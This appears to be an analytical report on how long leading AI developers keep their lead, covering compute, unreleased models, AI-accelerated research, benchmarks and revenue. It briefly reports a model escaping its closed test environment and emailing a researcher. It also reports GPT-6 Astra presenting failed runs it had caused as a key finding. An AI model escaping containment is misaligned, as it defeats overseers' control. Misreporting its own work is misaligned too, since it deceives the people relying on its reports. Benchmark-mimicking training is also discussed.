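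This is about 7% of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. By their figures, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equal to roughly 690,000 H100s. Together, these chips would provide about 40% of the computing power OpenAI was using three months earlier, although Chinese companies also have older Huawei chips and some from Nvidia.

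DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. But they have a harder time paying for sites like DeepSeek's, because the six leading ones earn only about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had recently said it might be widening.

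### Why Google and Anthropic could pass OpenAI

Of the companies that soon had their own reasoning models, only Google and Anthropic later took the top place from OpenAI. Anthropic did so with about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing capacity in December 2025. So a developer apparently doesn't need as much compute as the leader, but it seems to need a similar amount, and a tenth has not been enough.

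Compute probably matters so much because research requires it. Most of the compute AI labs use for development goes into experiments, not the final training run. A lab with ten times as many chips can test more ideas and test them at a larger scale, which matters because some ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one. Published methods and copied outputs spare a follower some of those experiments, but only for things another developer has already done. To overtake the leader, the follower has to find further improvements on its own.

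Organisation and judgement matter too, because several companies with large computing budgets have not taken the lead. Grok 4 scored just below o3 on the ECI despite its huge training run, and Epoch AI considers both Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficient for their size. By 2026, SpaceX was renting out some of its computing capacity to Google and Anthropic, which had both already overtaken it. Meta had about a million H100 equivalents, almost as much compute as Anthropic and possibly more, yet it reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, its planned open-weight flagship, in favour of a closed model.

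OpenAI's own GPT-4.5 is a counter-example. It was the company's largest conventional model, but it scored two points lower on the ECI than DeepSeek-R1, which had come out a month earlier. By the compute estimates above, R1 used around a thousandth as much training compute. Even if the estimate for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, reasoning made up for a roughly hundredfold difference.

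## Could unreleased models and AI-assisted research make a lead last?

They could, but only if one developer speeds up much more than its rivals, and the public evidence doesn't show that happening. Leading developers often have a better model in-house for weeks or months before customers can use it. Since late 2025 Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast as before, largely because AI helps with the research. But OpenAI seems to have kept pace, and neither company has published figures that show whose unreleased models are better.

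### How long a model can stay hidden

Rankings such as the ECI count a model from its release. By then the model may be several months old.

| Model | In existence by | Customers could use it from | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, when Anthropic announced it | 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, with a similar ECI score | About 2 months |

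The o3 that customers got in April differed slightly from the model OpenAI had shown in December, so some of the 117 days went into changing it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it thought a general release was too dangerous. Kai Williams, in an article reprinted in Fred Talks (2026), describes how an early version of the model broke out of its closed test environment and emailed an Anthropic researcher about it.

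OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models again in late 2026. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by a model that customers could not use. Anthropic's December charts include three internal models, from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released the same month.

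A hidden model makes the real lead longer than the public one only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does:

real lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on the ECI about eleven and a half months after GPT-4's release, but OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for seven months before releasing it. If Anthropic held Claude 3 Opus back for three months (an invented figure), the real lag was about fifteen and a half months. If both companies held their models back for seven months, the real lag was the same as the public one.

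### How soon a rival matched Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Later that month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On AISI's expert-level tests of narrower skills, such as reverse engineering, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%.

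OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in the few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the two companies probably had models of similar strength in-house at about the same time. Anthropic's earlier announcement doesn't prove that it had its model first.

AISI soon tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few runs, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable, even without a new release.

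The most recent results cover only OpenAI. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI expects to test other companies' best models, but until it does, it is unclear whether OpenAI had a large lead here or none.

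### The feedback argument, step by step

A hidden model does more for its developer than wait for release. In the feedback argument, the developer uses it to build the next one:

1. A reasoning model attempts many hard problems and writes out its work.
2. A program checks the answers and keeps the correct solutions.
3. The developer cuts the dead ends out of those solutions and trains the next model on them. The new model can then solve directly what the old one solved only after many wrong turns.
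4. The new model attempts harder problems. It also writes code and runs experiments for the company's researchers.
5. The researchers find better training methods sooner, so the model after that arrives sooner too.

The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in a January 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong. Gwern thought much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor, and was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro instead of using the computing power to train o3.

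Any developer with a reasoning model can generate and check solutions, so a lasting advantage would have to come from faster research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

Suppose a leader's next generation of models takes four months to build, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The leader finishes new generations after 4, 7.2, 9.8 and 11.8 months. A follower goes through the same process four months later. At the start it is one generation behind. After a year the leader has finished four new generations and the follower only two, and after 16 months the follower is three behind. The lag stays at four months, but the difference in ability grows much larger.

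Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a commercial version of the loop, in which revenue pays for more compute. A company that keeps its best model private for long saves the chips needed to serve it but gives up some of that revenue.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

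METR measured how fast Anthropic's models are improving on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR guesses AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

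Much of this acceleration is invisible from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a chart of only the released models could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend of about 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months of progress at once. Adding the later internal models makes a steeper trend more convincing than a single jump. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

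Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it thinks keeping this information from rivals helps protect its position.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. This lower figure is the most relevant one for the length of leads. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its rise since then look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

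### How much faster do the researchers have to work?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling a company's overall progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted parts.

Models improve through larger training runs and through better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, better methods must contribute three times as much as before to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

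pace of research = *k* × √(labour × experiment compute)

Here *k* is a constant. With the same experiment compute, researchers must do nine times as much work to find better methods three times as fast. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about the first step. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is therefore ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

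Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and found that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output under every economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI-written code may well be longer. If Cotra's formula is right, doubling labour would speed up the search for better methods by only 41%.

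### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. For a test text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ), and perplexity = *e*^loss

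where *p*(*w*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. OpenAI says that models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

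*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two line segments to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A company four months behind OpenAI in pretraining would have a loss about 0.007 higher at the old rate and about 0.05 higher at the new one.

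Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from post-training and the move to reasoning models such as o1. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

The steep part of the curve may be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Toby Ord suggests the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token. Even if the fall is real, the record doesn't show how much of it came from AI-assisted research rather than larger training runs or better data.

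### Can anyone compare OpenAI with Anthropic?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning. His figures for OpenAI's models, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), make the problem plain:

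| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o with the same loss, which fits Epoch's assumption that OpenAI built one on the other. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

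Loss still captures a good part of progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* analyzes open-weight reasoning models and finds that their ECI score at any given loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight record (95% interval 35% to 75%). So perhaps half of these models' progress came from something other than better pretraining. The share may be different for OpenAI or Anthropic.

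The two companies' loss values can't be compared, because each company uses its own code as the test text, as The Rupture Brief explains in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If Anthropic's code is more repetitive, an equally good model will predict it better and so have a lower loss. Kaplan thinks one can compare only how quickly each company's loss is falling. Even that comparison is approximate, since repetitive code may also leave less room for improvement.

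METR's sevenfold figure for OpenAI is about prediction errors before reinforcement learning, and its twofold figure for Anthropic is about benchmark scores of finished models, so the two analyses don't show that OpenAI has sped up more than Anthropic. A fair comparison of the unreleased models would need both companies to run the same unpublished tests, or let the same outside evaluators run them. Kaplan's post discusses evaluators who work inside the labs.

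The two companies also differ in what they are willing to reveal. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published its curve twelve days later, a month after it redacted most of METR's key evidence.

### If only one developer speeds up

Suppose two developers both gain 14 ECI points a year, the recent pace of the frontier, and the follower is four months behind. The score gap is then 14 × 4/12, or 4.7 points. The table shows where they stand a year later if one or both double their pace:

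| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Score gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 14 points a year | 4.7 points | 4 months |
| 28 | 14 | 18.7 points | 8 months |
| 28 | 14 for six months, then 28 | 11.7 points | 5 months |
| 28 | 28 | 4.7 points | 2 months |

In the second row, the leader gains 28 points and the follower 14, so the gap grows by 14 points. The leader passed the follower's new score four months into the year, so the lag is eight months. Each further year at these speeds would add six months to the lag. In the last row, the gap is 4.7 points, the same as at the start, but the leader now covers that distance in two months.

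If the follower speeds up six months after the leader does, it falls another seven points behind, and then the gap stops growing. The leader keeps that added advantage in ability.

By METR's estimate, Anthropic would have been improving by about 28 points a year since October 2025. If only Anthropic had sped up, it should have gained about 14 points on OpenAI by now. But on Epoch's index, the gap between Anthropic's best released model and OpenAI's narrowed only from 3.4 points in October 2025 to 2 points in autumn 2026. Anthropic's internal models may be further ahead, but OpenAI has internal models too. Most likely, both companies have sped up, and some of Anthropic's acceleration is specific to its own index.

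### Why rivals may speed up too

People inside the industry don't expect only one company to automate its research. A joint statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced in his newsletter warns that "the world's leading AI companies" believe they could be close to doing so, and that each is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The companies may not benefit equally. One view published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that Anthropic gets a larger speed-up than OpenAI because its best internal models are more helpful to engineers. A reader who had used both companies' public models doubted this because they found OpenAI's better at difficult engineering and mathematics.

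Rivals can also use the leader's released models for their own coding and experiments, so the leader's private advantage is only the difference between its internal model and the best one anyone can buy. During the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, that difference was large for most companies but probably small for OpenAI, which had GPT-5.5.

The need to run experiments limits how much a better AI assistant can speed up research. Suppose AI makes the leader's researchers ten times as productive and the follower's five times. By Cotra's formula, if both labs have equal computing power for experiments, the leader finds better methods only √2, or about 1.41, times as fast as the follower. If the leader also has twice the computing power, it finds them twice as fast. A gap in computing power would hurt a poorer follower more than OpenAI or Anthropic, whose budgets are similar.

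The final training run may matter less. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A follower that learned Anthropic's methods could therefore afford a similar run.

Methods leak, and AI assistance should help competitors turn a vague description into working code faster. Researchers still did most of this work themselves when the first followers matched o1. A leader with faster research may discover more, but each discovery may keep it ahead for less time.

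## Does the top benchmark score bring an advantage in use?

A top benchmark score is only loosely tied to an advantage in use. The models that top the ECI also tend to do best on tests built from real office work, but a lead of a point or two has not reliably brought more users or revenue. Benchmark scores can also mislead about who is ahead, because real leads are hard to see once the top models score near the maximum, and training on tasks that resemble public tests can make followers look closer than they are.

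### How saturation shrinks a lead

When OpenAI launched o1, GPQA Diamond was one of the hardest science tests available. GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%, a lead of 27 points that anyone could see. Epoch AI's page on *o1* now lists a best score of 97%. The test has 198 questions, so the best model gets about six wrong, and a rival that gets ten wrong is only two points behind. Other tests from o1's time are at different stages:

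| Benchmark | o1 | Best score now |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 95% | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | 77% | 97% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 31% | 99% |
| SimpleBench | 40% | 95% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 55% |

o1 now shares 124th place among 248 models on the ECI, 32 points below the leader. On MATH Level 5 it is only three points below the best score, because it had nearly saturated that test already.

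Models soon get near-perfect scores on harder tests too. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, contains research-level questions. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

Those two scores show what saturation does to a lead. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) for a score *s*, rose steadily over the 14 months. They went from −2.94 to 3.71, or about 0.475 a month. A follower four months behind is then always 1.9 lower in log-odds, which gives these scores:

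| Leader | Follower, four months behind | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 37 points |
| 97.6% | 86% | 12 points |
| 99.6% | 97.6% | 2 points |

This is only an illustration, since real scores rise in jumps. The lag is four months in every row, yet by the last row a reader of the leaderboard would call the two models equal.

A two-point gap is also smaller than the differences that test settings can cause. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, and it attributes the discrepancy to different settings.

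Companies also choose which results to advertise. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that company blog posts and press releases have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers in defining the state of the art. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a security test called ExploitBench. No later model can beat any of those scores by more than two percentage points. Lee found the same model three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, where there was still room to improve.

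### Why open-weight models look closer on public tests

A LessWrong post by the team that runs WeirdML, *how far behind are open models*, compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Nine are public, and eight are private, so outsiders can't download their questions. For most benchmarks, the team set a threshold at every five percentage points. It then measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model passing each threshold, which gave about 110 gaps.

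The best open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On both, the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. By contrast, most other measures of open-weight and Chinese models show the lag holding steady or shrinking.

The team suspects that open developers either fail to filter test questions out of their training data or train towards the tests. Training towards the tests doesn't require leaked questions. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build RL environments that closely mimic a public benchmark's tasks. It might write thousands of new problems in the same format, with the same kind of automatic check, and train until the reward stops rising. The model gets better at those problems, but its score can rise much more than its ability on unfamiliar work. This is a side effect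 of the method o1 made popular, because RL needs tasks with checkable answers and a benchmark is a ready-made pattern for them.

Closed developers can do the same, but the LessWrong post suggests they depend on it less because they have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

Some of the difference between public and private tests may come from the testing itself. Private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies serve the models badly. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one open model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some hosts and below 40% with others. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch all use such companies, and the WeirdML team says that subtle faults are hard to detect or rule out. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath,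 one of the private tests, could also have raised closed models' scores on it. So open models probably do worse on private tests, but the near-doubling of the lag is a rough figure.

If open models do worse on private tests, the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured may be too short. The size of the error depends on Epoch's mix of public and private tests. For example, if the lag were five months on public tests and nine on private ones, the average would be six months if three-quarters of the tests were public and eight if three-quarters were private.

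The LessWrong post guesses that the lag in everyday work is even longer, but labels this speculation. Interconnects reports that open models are less robust in use, for example with very long inputs, and that users have to restart their agents more often. It still considers open models the same kind of model as closed ones, and closer to them than many people expected.

### When the lower-scoring model was the better tool

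Cloutier and colleagues describe three cases in which scores and usefulness came apart:

- GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their own set of agent benchmarks, but they found that this didn't make it better to use. Experts valued Opus 4.5 for its reliability.
- Anthropic never fought for the top of the reasoning leaderboards in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Google took turns there while Anthropic made Claude the default coding agent.
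- Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the same set, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work.

Part of the explanation is that customers use a model inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools and files and runs it through many steps. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI's harness, Codex, was crude compared with Anthropic's Claude Code in late 2025. A benchmark that gives every model the same harness doesn't measure this difference.

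SemiAnalysis, the firm that made these judgements, has a commercial interest in them. Its article advertises its paid model of Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances, and that model looks more valuable if public benchmarks miss what drives revenue. The preference for Fable is also one office's opinion, with no blind comparison to support it. In the firm's favour, it published results from its own tests that conflicted with its own preference.

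The same thing happened in November 2026 on the firm's GDPx benchmark. Kan and colleagues scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 19.3% and Fable 5.2 at 16.4%, yet called OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with". Mowshowitz (2026) also noted unpromising early feedback from users in *AI #195*, although Astra matched Fable on the ECI.

Kan and colleagues think the benchmark is right and the complaints are about how the model interacts with users. They say most people who post about models online aren't working on problems hard enough to need the strongest one. That is a fair point, but it means the top score mainly benefits people with very hard problems. A chip designer stuck on one may put up with an unpleasant model, but someone writing routine code has little reason to. Users' opinions also differ. The Latent Space team had early access to the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, put more than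 20 billion tokens through it, and judged it a fully capable AI engineer.

### What happens on real work

Epoch AI reports that it tested the leading models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

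*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart.

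In November Hong tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the ECI. None met the standard for an employee, so even the models with the highest index scores could not do the job unsupervised.

A simple calculation shows why meeting most of the criteria isn't enough. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the model meets each one independently with the same probability:

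| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

In practice, a model that gets one thing right is more likely to get the next one right, so the true figures would be less extreme. But the pattern fits the results on AA-Briefcase, a test built from multi-week office projects with thousands of scattered emails, messages and files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but fully solved only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

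The table also gives a reason to take small leads seriously. An increase from 90% to 97% doubles the share of work that nobody has to fix, even though it looks like the last few points of a saturated benchmark. Something like this may already have happened with basic chart-making, one of Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and partly automated the step.

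Freelance work shows a similar effect. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports completion rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the index first came out, the best agent completed 2.5%. Fable 5 was less than four points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the ECI, but it completed two and a half times as many projects.

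So a better model tends to be more useful, even if the ECI is a poor guide to how much more. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on tests like this one to go along with real usefulness, but they say the tasks are too neatly defined for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

### Who earns more?

Anthropic earns more than OpenAI on the latest figures. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to an EconoTimes article on the company's securities filing, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late November that OpenAI's was heading towards about $70 billion. At that point the two companies' best public models were tied on the ECI at about 174 and had the same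 list price, so neither a higher ECI score nor a lower list price explains Anthropic's lead in revenue.

Revenue hasn't followed the ranking from quarter to quarter either. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion, about two and a half times the previous quarter's $4.7 billion, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). OpenAI topped the ECI for at least the first ten of the second quarter's thirteen weeks. In the third quarter, Fable 5 led the index for at least two months, based on Epoch's September scores, but Anthropic's growth slowed. Nolan reports that its revenue rose 47% that quarter, to $17 billion, and that it returned to an operating loss.

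Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, thinks OpenAI's financial accounts may turn out to look better than Anthropic's, citing OpenAI's large consumer business and accelerating revenue. OpenAI's huge audience began with ChatGPT's launch in 2022, almost two years before o1, so reasoning models contributed little to it.

### Did reasoning training make these products possible?

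o1's approach seems to have been useful for much more than winning mathematics contests, although the revenue figures can be read otherwise. Anthropic announced Claude Code on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, and made it generally available in May 2025. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annual revenue grew by more than $65 billion between then and August 2026. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries something else, which is very close to what RL with software tests rewards. o1's time horizon on METR's tasks was about 39 minutes, and the best model's is now 17 hours and 25 minutes, about 27 times as long. Companies probably would not pay so much for agents that could manage only the shorter tasks.

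Anthropic had evidently found ways besides reasoning to make its models useful in practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, roughly matched o1-preview on METR's software tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning switched off, beat o1 at customer service.

RL on checkable tasks was probably necessary for the coding products of 2025 and 2026. But every serious competitor had the method by February 2025, so having it can't explain why some earned more from it than others. The difference more likely came from the software each company built around its models and what it trained them to do. Anthropic, for example, favored practical work over contest mathematics early on.

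Pushing RL further may even make a model worse to use. Kan and colleagues blame the unpleasantness of OpenAI's latest models on very heavy RL combined with poor examples for supervised fine-tuning. They are guessing about OpenAI's training from the outside, but if they are right, the training that took GPT-6.2 Astra to the top of their benchmark also made it less pleasant to work with.
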